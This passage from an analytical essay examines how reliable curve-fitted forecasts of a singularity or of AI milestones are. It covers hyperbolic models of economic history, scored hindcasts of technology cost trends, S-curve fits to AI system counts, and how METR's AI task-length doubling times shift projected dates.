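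This fits the long-run data well but explains the steadiness of recent growth less well. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about 1.7%. He also argues that standard growth models produce constant growth only when the economist assumes it for one of the inputs. If every input depends on output, growth in these models usually either speeds up or dies away.

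The acceleration could also reverse. When Roodman added a natural resource that production uses up, the simulated economy began to grow explosively and then collapsed to zero. He therefore reads the model's projection of infinite output as a sign of instability in either direction, and considers AI the most plausible cause of a large increase in output.

Recent work on productivity points towards slower growth. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared two equations for total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital don't explain. In the exponential equation, each year's expected gain is proportional to the current level. In the additive one, the gain is constant, so the percentage growth rate falls. They found strong evidence for the additive equation across countries and periods, even when they started from a low prior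 probability for it. In the notation above, additive growth means an ε of −1, compared with Roodman's +0.55. Both results can hold because world output also grows with population and capital, but productivity alone then gives no sign of a hyperbola.

### Guesses before 1500

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, accepts that growth sped up around the Industrial Revolution but disputes that this continued an older trend. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. When he fitted the growth equation to the population data up to 1700, the range for ε ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. This range includes exponential growth (ε = 0) and excludes Kremer's value of 1, and its upper end is just below Roodman's 0.55.

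Output estimates are worse than population estimates because they derive partly from them. According to Roodman, DeLong found that between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He then applied this relation to Kremer's population growth rates back to 1 million BCE. For most of history, a curve fitted to DeLong's output series is therefore largely a second fit to the population data.

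Roodman avoided this method but had to make his own assumptions. He set income at $400 a year for 10,000 BCE and all earlier dates, and filled gaps before 1500 by letting income rise and fall with population. As a result, income falls in his series after the Black Death, although historians think survivors in Europe became richer.

The figures for prehistory can contain simple mistakes. Hanson replaced some of Kremer's oldest population figures with newer ones, including an estimate of half a million people from a 1984 paper. Roodman multiplied that paper's area by its population density and got 9.65 million. If the larger figure is right, part of the hunting mode's curve starts from a population about twenty times too small.

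Published world population totals rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate because, as Roodman notes, researchers copied and adjusted one another's numbers. In a climate-modelling database that he used, the uncertainty is 25% either way for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BCE.

An error of that size in one figure can change whether growth appears to have accelerated before 1500. In DeLong's figures, population grew 2.5-fold between the year 1 and 1500. At the same rate, it would have grown about 450-fold over the previous 10,000 years, but it grew only 43-fold, so growth must have sped up. If the true population in the year 1 was 1.5 times DeLong's figure, the rate after the year 1 would produce only 30-fold growth over 10,000 years, while population actually grew 64-fold in the 10,000 years before, so growth slowed down.

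### The replies to Garfinkel

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, accepted in a reply that the data for the first 1,500 years are too noisy to show acceleration. He still preferred a continuous, noisy acceleration to three exponentials. The three-exponential model has more constants to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong, but he thought it fit the data after 1500 very badly. He took those to be the only data Garfinkel considered reliable.

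Garfinkel answered that a transition between two ways of life needn't look like the sum of two exponentials. He added that the data after 1500 are also poor, and that potatoes and maize from the Americas probably gave population a one-off boost. He thinks a sudden change is plausible because foragers, farmers and industrial societies grew for different reasons. For example, farmers grew by clearing land and breeding better crops, and industrial societies by using fossil fuels and organised research.

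Christiano thought a long list of causes weakened the case for several exponentials, because many causes changing at different times add up to a smooth curve. Garfinkel replied that the causes changed within the same few centuries and that some set off others. In one account, trade raised English wages, high wages made labour-saving machines worthwhile, and cheap coal powered them. This is a reasonable answer for the Industrial Revolution, but it gives no rule for predicting when the next such chain will start.

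Roodman objected that Garfinkel mostly tests whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (an ε of 1), when any positive ε makes the curve reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman also argued that we can't judge which curve fits better without first specifying how the errors behave, because a large enough error term lets any curve fit. If a curve is wrong, its errors tend to run in the same direction for long stretches.

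Roodman's own model has a problem by that standard, as the percentiles since 1960 show. When fitted only to data up to 1700, it assigns a probability of about 10% to output as high as that of 1820. He therefore finds it plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, and puts "significant weight" on all of them being in the past. He has not seen a simple equation that produces such episodes, so a forecaster who prefers this account has no formula for dating the next one.

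Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* concludes that accelerating growth is a reasonable but ambiguous fit to the past. That seems fair for the last thousand years but generous for earlier periods. Christiano likewise takes only "maybe, maybe not" from the long-run data. He thinks this is enough to reject a strong presumption that the future will resemble the recent past, and he looks at current technology for anything more specific.

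In Roodman's model, the average of all possible future outputs is infinite, so giving the model even a tiny weight makes a forecaster's overall average infinite too. But both averages are infinite only because the equation allows infinite output. Any physical ceiling on output would make them finite, and the forecaster's average would then depend on the ceiling and on the weight given to the model, neither of which can be determined from economic history.

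## Technology trends whose forecasts have been scored

Dozens of technologies have long cost records, so researchers can check how often curves fitted to such records give accurate forecasts. They can't do this for world output, which has only one history. In a test called a hindcast, a researcher fits an equation to the costs known by, say, 1990 and compares its forecast with what happened next. Researchers have run thousands of hindcasts on products from transistors to beer.

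### Costs as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested a noisy version of Moore's law on 53 technologies. Moore's law originally described the number of transistors on a chip, but the term now also covers any cost that falls by a roughly constant percentage each year. If y is the natural logarithm of the cost, their model is

y(next year) = y(this year) + drift + shock.

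The drift is the average yearly change, which is negative for a falling cost. The shocks are random and permanent, with a typical size of K. If a shortage of materials makes solar panels 10% more expensive this year, the model's cost forecast for every later year also rises by 10%.

To forecast the cost h years ahead, Farmer and Lafond add h times the estimated drift to the latest value of y. They estimate the drift by averaging the last m yearly changes, so the estimate depends only on the first and last observations in that period. This makes the forecast sensitive to an error in the last observation. With five yearly changes, a last observation that is 10% too high makes a ten-year forecast 33% too high. With 33, the forecast is 13% too high.

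The forecast error has two parts. The h future shocks add up to a variance of h·K². The estimated drift has a variance of K²/m, and the forecast multiplies any error in it by h, which adds h²·K²/m. The total is

variance of the error = K²·(h + h²/m).

The two parts are equal when the horizon h is as long as the period used to estimate the drift. The typical error grows with the square root of h over much shorter horizons, and in proportion to h over much longer ones. More data reduce only the second part.

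Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years, each from five yearly changes. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. They attribute this to persistent shocks, with 63% of each year's shock carrying over into the next year's change. This multiplies the variance by up to (1 + 0.63)²/(1 + 0.63²), or 1.9. They chose 63% to match the errors, so the model did not predict their overall size. Averaging estimates from the individual cost records gave only 25%, so part of the extra error may have another cause, such as changes in the drift. Still, one constant matched the errors at nearly all horizons from one to 20 years, which is good evidence for the predicted growth of errors with the horizon.

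The choice of technologies makes the method look better than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen significantly over the whole record, including nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, progress over the longest horizons was slightly slower than forecast.

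### From a cost error to a date error

Farmer and Lafond used their method to forecast the price of solar modules, which was $0.82 per watt in 2013. From 33 yearly changes in the logarithm of the price, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15. At that drift, the price would reach $0.30 about ten years later, in 2023, since the natural logarithm of 0.82/0.30 is 1.006.

For h = 10 and m = 33, the bracket in the formula is 13.0, and the carry-over of shocks raises it to 23.5. Multiplying by K² gives a variance of 0.53, so the typical error is 0.73, which means that the price could easily be twice or half the forecast. Dividing 0.73 by the drift gives a rough date error of seven years. A fuller calculation finds the year in which the chance of a price at or below $0.30 reaches a given level:

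| Chance that modules cost $0.30 or less | With 33 yearly changes | With 5 yearly changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 16% | 2018 | 2017 |
| 50% | 2023 | 2023 |
| 84% | 2036 | 2115 |

A milestone can arrive much further after its forecast date than before it, because uncertainty keeps growing until the target is reached. When the drift is estimated from only five yearly changes, it is so uncertain that the method can hardly give a latest date.

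Dates are usually easier to forecast for technologies that improve quickly. Their shocks tend to be larger, but by a smaller factor than their drift. With the same horizon and amount of data, the date error would be roughly two years for transistors (drift −0.50, K 0.24) and nearly 20 years for primary aluminium (drift −0.02, K 0.08).

The solar forecast turned out well. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, put the 2023 module price at $0.26 per watt in 2020 dollars, or slightly less in the 2013 dollars the forecast used. This is only one outcome, though, and the forecast's 95% range for 2023 was wide. It ran from $0.07 to $1.26 per watt, so even a price well above the 2013 level would have counted as a success.

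### Does production predict costs better than time?

In 1936, after studying aircraft, Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared Wright's law with Moore's law and four other equations in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind.

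One of the six equations, from the economist William Nordhaus, combined time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. Another equation with an extra constant did worse than Wright's law at long horizons, probably for the same reason. Choosing the equation with the best fit could therefore have led to one of the worst forecasts.

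Nagy and colleagues found that the square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly with the forecast horizon, by about 2.5% a year. Using data up to 2009, they forecast that household solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range is four times the bottom for 2020 and about 27 times the bottom for 2030. The errors also varied about ten times as much between technologies as between the equations used to forecast them.

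Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with solar modules, whose cumulative production grew by 37% a year and whose cost fell by 23% with each doubling of cumulative production. Together, these rates imply that the cost fell by 11% a year, which matches the observed average annual fall. In the paper's hindcasts for 51 technologies, the two laws usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

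Wright's law did slightly better in those hindcasts, but Lafond and colleagues supplied it with the actual future production. To get a date from Wright's law, a real forecaster has to forecast production first, which adds an error that the hindcasts leave out. Moore's law is therefore the more practical choice while production keeps growing at its old rate.

At current growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all useful energy by around 2036, according to Baumgärtner and Farmer, so their growth must slow before then. Moore's law gives a median solar cost of about $8 per megawatt-hour in 2050, while Wright's law gives $12 to $15 in plausible scenarios for cutting emissions. The hindcasts can't show which forecast is right, because they include few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially.

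### A floor under the cost of wind power

Baumgärtner and Farmer also found a case in which a single exponential could give the wrong answer. They split the cost of wind power into the turbines and the other costs of building a wind farm, such as installation. Turbines have become about 4% cheaper each year since 1980, but the other costs have not fallen in almost three decades. If both trends continue, the total will approach a floor of about $35 per megawatt-hour. An exponential fitted to the total would give a date for wind power reaching $30, but in the split forecast the cost never falls that low. For solar power, both parts have fallen by about 12% a year, so there is no floor yet.

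The floor is also an extrapolation, and cheaper installation would remove it. But a plausible reason for the floor is that turbines became cheaper partly by becoming larger, and larger turbines are harder to install. When Baumgärtner and Farmer refitted the wind forecast without the latest data, their results were statistically equivalent to the actual costs.

They scored forecasts of how far each country's non-equipment costs differ from the world average. Two years ahead, the correlation between forecast and outcome was 0.78 for solar and 0.63 for wind. They did not run a full hindcast of their worldwide forecasts, because a test on two short cost records would be meaningless. They also report that renewable costs have typically fallen within the 95% ranges of earlier forecasts made with Farmer and Lafond's method, while the large economic models used in climate policy greatly overestimated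 those costs.

This record is better than that of any of the singular dates above. But the four papers are not fully independent, because Farmer co-wrote all of them and the three older ones share most of their data. The record is also limited to costs that fall roughly exponentially, over horizons of up to about 20 years. None of the tests involved a curve that reaches infinity.

### Why early data don't reveal a ceiling

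Exponential improvement must eventually stop, so many forecasters prefer S-curves. As with the simulated epidemic above, early data barely constrain the ceiling, and that uncertainty can move a forecast date by years. Suppose a quantity follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100, and a forecaster measures it in years 0, 2, 4 and 6. The table compares that curve with an exponential and with a logistic curve whose ceiling is 1,000.

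| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 2.62 |
| 4 | 6.95 | 6.78 | 6.74 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 17.3 | 17.3 |
| 10 | 60 | 106 | 114 |
| 14 | 92 | 441 | 753 |

In the first four rows, both alternatives stay within 3% of the true curve. If the measurements are accurate only to 5%, the forecaster can't tell whether the ceiling is 100, 1,000 or absent. But the three curves give very different dates. The quantity reaches 90 in year 13.6 if the ceiling is 100 and in year 9.6 if it is 1,000. It reaches 150 soon after year 10 on the other two curves and never on the true one. The ceiling becomes easy to see only around the true curve's midpoint, in year 9.

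Alain Debecker and Modis measured this problem in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (1994) by running about 35,000 fits on simulated data. They tabulated how the uncertainty in the ceiling, growth rate and midpoint depends on the errors in the data and on how much of the curve the data cover. Their rule of thumb requires data from at least half of the curve, with each point accurate to better than 10%. The milestones in Modis's own fit only just cover half. The rule also assumes a logistic curve, and real data may not follow one.

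### Three waves of AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, treat the history of AI as three overlapping waves. They fit a sum of three logistic S-curves to the cumulative number of well-known AI systems from 1950 to 2023. In this fit, the current wave grows fastest in mid-2024. They expect the wave to fade around 2035 to 2040 unless there is a theoretical breakthrough, and conclude that a technological singularity is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

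Jin and colleagues base part of their case on the multi-logistic curve fitting better than an exponential, with an R² of 0.9996 against 0.945. But an exponential has no singular date, so rejecting it does little to rule out a singularity. They also tried the log-periodic power law, a curve used to study market bubbles, in which the growth rate becomes infinite at a finite date. Its R² was 0.9995. On the Akaike criterion, which penalises extra constants and gives better models lower scores, the two curves practically tied at 168.6 and 168.9. The multi-logistic curve was clearly better only for systems built by academics. All these scores measure the fit to past data, and Jin and colleagues did not run a hindcast.

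The data also end before the fitted midpoint. In 2023 the current wave had reached only about 42% of its fitted ceiling, so the ceiling should be poorly determined, and their own results confirm this. Besides fitting all systems together, they fitted separate curves to systems from academia, from industry and from collaborations between the two. Putting dates into their published constants gives these totals, rounded to the nearest ten:

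| Systems | Total in 2023 | Total in 2040 | Midpoint of the latest wave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academia | 260 | 340 | 2017.6 |
| Industry | 330 | 620 | 2022.8 |
| Collaborations | 180 | 290 | 2021.7 |
| Sum of the three | 770 | 1,250 | about 2022 |
| All systems, fitted together | 770 | 1,700 | 2024.5 |

The sum of the separate curves matches the joint curve in 2023, but by 2040 the two differ by 450 systems. The curves also differ on whether growth had already peaked when the data ended, although all of them have an R² above 0.998.

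The published 95% bands don't include this uncertainty, because Jin and colleagues calculated them with a formula for straight lines. With the typical error of their fit, the formula gives a band of fewer than ten systems on either side in 2040.

They checked the result against the number of AI papers on the preprint site arXiv, which gave a midpoint of 2024.9, but that series also ends in 2023, so it has the same weakness. They also fitted single logistic curves to internet users and to the number of transistors in new graphics chips, and both level off after 2035. The number of internet users is limited by the number of people. The transistor forecast is more doubtful, because a single logistic curve leaves out the next innovation. *The real cost of sequencing* describes decades of exponential progress in chips as a series of S-curves, each from a different innovation.

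The AI forecast also leaves out a possible fourth wave. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that a breakthrough could start one but don't try to date it, so their conclusion assumes that none will come soon. With their constants, the first two waves level off at 79 systems. A forecast based on those two waves alone would have been too low by a factor of almost ten by 2023.

A count of systems is a weak measure of what AI can do. A singularity would depend on the abilities of the best systems, which could improve quickly even while the number of new systems fell. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete has doubled faster since 2024 than it did before.

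This doesn't refute the fit to the counts, because on the joint curve the yearly number of new systems in 2026 is still within a few per cent of its peak and falls to half the peak only in 2032. The separate curves could be tested sooner, because they give about 60 new systems in 2026, compared with about 90 on the joint curve.

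## AI task length: the fitted doubling time and the date it implies

METR, a research nonprofit, scores AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a skilled person. The best models' scores rose from two seconds in 2019 to about 12 hours in February 2026. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, calls METR's plot of these scores the most famous chart in AI. Forecasters extend its trend line to predict when models will complete tasks that take a month or a year, and the date they get depends heavily on the year in which they start the line.

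### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. An eight-hour task is to make a trading program run 30 times faster, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Professionals with about five years of experience made timed attempts at most of the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or a researcher's estimate if there are none.

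Each AI model then attempts each task about eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, and h and β are constants fitted separately for each model. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. β sets how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 80% and solving for t gives the 80% time horizon, h·(1/4)^(1/β).

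For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, h is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 1 hour 10 minutes, so β is about 0.6. With these values, the curve predicts an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 17% chance on a task of 167 hours, or one working month. METR can't check the second prediction because it has no tasks longer than 30 hours.

A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long a model can work alone. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the paper's main authors lists confusing the two among the common misreadings and says he thinks many people overstate the precision of the scores. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The human times also come from people new to the project, who need longer than someone who knows the code.

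### The doubling time depends on where the fit starts

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. Horizons doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They trust this slope more than any single horizon, because a task set that happens to be easy for AI raises all the scores together, which affects the slope less than the individual horizons.

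"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" extends the line to 167 hours and gives a central date of mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. The interval covers only noise in the data. The paper attributes most of the uncertainty to possible changes in the trend and to differences between the test tasks and real work. The date also depends on starting from the fitted line. OpenAI's o3, the best model of the time, had a horizon of 110 minutes, roughly twice what the line gives for its release date. Starting from o3 instead would have moved the date to the end of 2028.

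In January 2026, METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks and refitted the trend. Horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/12), or 3.8 doublings, and going to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4. Multiplying by the doubling time and counting from February 2026 gives these dates:

| Fit starts in | Doubling time | Working month (167 hours) | Working year (2,000 hours) |
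| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | November 2027 |
| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | September 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | February 2028 | January 2030 |

The choice of window shifts the projected date for tasks that take a working month by 13 months, and for tasks that take a working year by 26 months. A short window is better if the trend changed in 2024, but it contains few models. Kwa and colleagues said they had little confidence in the trend from 2024 and early 2025 because they had only seven frontier models from that period.

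Lee doubts that anyone can tell whether the recent acceleration is real, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. That is a fair caution about the 12-hour score, but METR calculated the 89-day doubling time before Opus 4.6 came out. According to akimakimov, in *AGI Progress Journal*, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell to about 123 days in February, when METR added Opus 4.6 and one other model. That change alone moves the projected date for tasks that take a working year two months earlier.

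The choice of tasks affects the forecast more. For models released since 2023, the older tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the newer ones gave 131, which shifts the projected date for tasks that take a person a working year by eight months. Kwa and colleagues also tried SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public software projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days. They suspect this is too short, because the estimates of how long people take to fix the easiest bugs are probably too low.

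Each doubling of task length may not represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

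The easy stretch does not explain the faster growth, which came after models had left it. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 minutes in March 2023 to 40 minutes in December 2024, doubling every 190 days. It then rose to 12 hours by February 2026, doubling about every 100 days. Nguyen and Fithian's result therefore makes the acceleration look larger.

### Doublings that get shorter

The fitted doubling time gets shorter as the window moves towards the present, so some forecasters expect it to keep shrinking. The best-known forecast of this kind comes from the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. In one version of that model, each doubling of the horizon takes a fixed percentage less time than the one before.

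If the next doubling takes T days and each later one is shorter by a share s, then n doublings take

T·(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)/s days.

As n grows, this approaches T/s, so the horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, as with the shrinking gaps between milestones. The ε used for hyperbolas above equals −ln(1 − s)/ln 2, or about 0.12 when s is 8%.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, but that comparison used only models released up to March 2025, and later scores look different. The table below assumes a current doubling time of 89 days and a share of 8%, chosen here so that the curve runs back to about the right date for GPT-2. It compares this curve with one that has a constant doubling time of 177 days and passes exactly through GPT-2 and Opus 4.6.

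| Model | Horizon | Actual release | Date on the 8% curve | Date with constant doubling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | February 2019 | January 2019 | February 2019 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | March 2023 | June 2023 | June 2022 |
| o1 | 40 minutes | December 2024 | October 2024 | January 2024 |
| GPT-5 | 3 hours | August 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | February 2026 | February 2026 | February 2026 |

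The shrinking doublings fit these five models clearly better. But so would a steady trend that switched to a faster steady trend around the end of 2024, and that curve never becomes infinite. The two explanations agree about the near future and disagree about anything much harder:

| Horizon | Constant 89-day doubling | Each doubling 8% shorter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One working month | January 2027 | December 2026 |
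| One working year | November 2027 | July 2027 |
| Ten working years | September 2028 | November 2027 |
| A hundred working years | July 2029 | March 2028 |
| Infinite | never | February 2029 |

The last date is T/s, which does not depend on the starting horizon. Suppose the best model of February 2026 could do only one-second tasks instead of 12-hour ones. With the same T and s, the horizon would still become infinite in February 2029, and it would reach a working year in September 2028, only 14 months later than in the table. With a constant doubling time of 89 days, the same change would delay reaching a working year by almost four years.

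The blogger titotal made this one of the main objections in a long critique of the *AI 2027* model in June 2025. He also argued that *AI 2027* gave little reason for its shrinking doubling times and that its curve fitted METR's earlier data badly. The objection about the starting value is mathematically correct. In practice, a forecaster who believed the best models could manage only one second would presumably not also believe their time horizon was doubling every 89 days, so the two inputs should change together. The model's dates still depend mostly on T and s, which are harder to measure than the current horizon.

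Whether the curve fits earlier data poorly, as the objection claims, depends on the constants. With a share of 10% and a current doubling time of 131 days, the curve places GPT-2's horizon in 2013, six years too early. With a share of 8% and a doubling time of 89 days, it is off by a month. A forecaster can improve the fit to earlier data only by changing these two constants, which also determine the forecast date.

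The authors accepted part of the criticism and revised the model. In late 2025 they replaced it with a new one that predicted coding would be fully automated several years later than the old model had, mainly because they assumed AI would help less with AI research before that point.

### How much one score can move

The starting value matters more in an ordinary exponential forecast, and Opus 4.6's score is unusually uncertain. In March 2026, METR (2026) published a study of how much its scores depend on modelling choices. METR had already corrected its curve-fitting method, which penalized steep curves and so overstated the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

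At the top of the scale, better results on easy tasks can lower a model's 50% horizon under the logistic fit. When METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Models sometimes fail tasks that should be trivial, and these failures flatten the fitted curve. A flatter curve stays above 50% for longer, and there are no tasks longer than 30 hours whose results could lower it.

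The choice of tasks had a larger effect. Leaving out the public tasks, about 15% of the total, changed most models' horizons by no more than 10%, but Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from the five public tasks in RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. METR takes this as an example of how much a few tasks can affect a model's estimated horizon.

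The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. METR reported that only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite had measured human times. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates, which would raise the best models' scores. To correct for this, METR added noise to the times, observed how the scores changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise.

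The table shows what these alternatives do to the date for a working month if the doubling time stays at 131 days.

| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | Working month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published score | 11 h 59 min | June 2027 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as successes | 9 h | August 2027 |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min | September 2027 |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | September 2027 |
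| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min | November 2027 |
| Bottom of METR's confidence interval | 5 h | November 2027 |
| Top of METR's confidence interval | 66 h | July 2026 |

More than halving the score delays the forecast date by five months, much less than the 13-month gap between the dates from the different windows. Changing the doubling time changes the length of every doubling in the forecast, while a change in the starting value like this one adds or removes only about one doubling.

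The doubling time is also less sensitive than the horizons themselves to changes in the human times. In ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%, which would roughly cancel METR's noise adjustment. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short compared with those for short tasks, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the fitted one.

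### Earlier forecasts and the limit of 16 hours

Horizons have grown faster than the long-run trend since Kwa and colleagues published it. One of them wrote in a January note that horizons rose about sixfold in the nine months after the paper. A doubling time of 207 days would have given a factor of 2.5, and the paper's 143 days for 2024 models would have given 3.8.

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of that year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th of about 40. The best score was then about five hours, which would have grown to just under 20 by the end of the year if it doubled a little less than twice a year. Within weeks, METR had scored Opus 4.6 at 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she concluded that her forecast already looked much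 too conservative. Starting from 12 hours in February, even the longest of METR's three doubling times implies 38 hours by the end of December.

However, METR's tasks can't be used to determine whether she was too low. METR (2026) described the task suite as nearly saturated in its February progress report. In May, when it added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Projecting from Opus 4.6's score with any of the three doubling times gives a horizon of 16 hours before the end of April, so scores stop being reliable just where the three trends would begin to separate. A working month is more than three doublings above that limit. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that measuring these abilities is getting harder.

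*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, extends METR's trend to tasks of 8, 40, 167 and 2,000 hours. It deals with the unreliable scores by leaving out every model that scores above 16 hours. This removes the strongest models but keeps weaker ones released at the same time, which could make the fitted trend too slow. The paper resamples the models 10,000 times to get a range for each date, and says that the range leaves out uncertainty in METR's choice of tasks.

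When direct scores are unavailable, others estimate horizons from broader indexes of AI ability. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports one such estimate by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. It puts the best available models at 30 to 40 hours in late 2026, apparently at 50% success. If Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February, horizons have since doubled about every six months, close to the trend since 2019. If its horizon was 7 hours, as it scored on private tasks, they have doubled about every four months. Whether 2026 looks like a slowdown therefore depends on the uncertain score for Opus 4.6.

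According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* curve had models completing tasks by now that take people months. Todd's estimate is well short of that, but Naam thinks even it greatly overstates what models do in practice, because internal records show 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that the 80% horizons inferred from the index are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

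Much of this gap could arise because METR's scale is based on how long tasks take people new to a project, while a company's own researchers already know their code. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's regular maintainers to fix the same problems. A factor of 18 would explain most of the gap at OpenAI, but a factor of 5 would leave a large part unexplained.

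OpenAI's records also give a growth rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. METR's logistic formula, fitted to these two points in each month with each range placed at its geometric middle, gives the following horizons:

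| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, the horizon doubled about every five months, which is between METR's doubling times of 131 and 196 days. At 80% success, it hardly grew. The 80% figures are less certain because they extend the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours, but Naam also finds slow growth at 80%. The tasks may have changed too, since researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents improve. Still, a forecaster could use these records to support either a fast trend or a very slow one by choosing the success rate.

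Despite the shortfall on task length, the AI Futures Project has returned to an early date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes the project's executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying in November that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all". The project had moved its forecast later by years in 2025 and then earlier again, a large change for a date now about a year away.

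The AI Futures Project updated its forecast after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI was already speeding up AI research at the company. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* puts this finding several months ahead of the *AI 2027* schedule. The scenario can therefore look too slow on research speed, although it can look too fast on task length. Outsiders can't check the research-speed comparison well because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, thezvi puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50% and says the project is more confident.

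### The fit doesn't supply a threshold

Forecasters usually want to know when an event will happen, such as the arrival of an "automated coder", the AI Futures Project's name for an AI that could do all of an AI company's coding. To date that event from the trend in task length, they must first decide how many hours long a task such an AI would have to complete, and they can't determine that number from METR's data.

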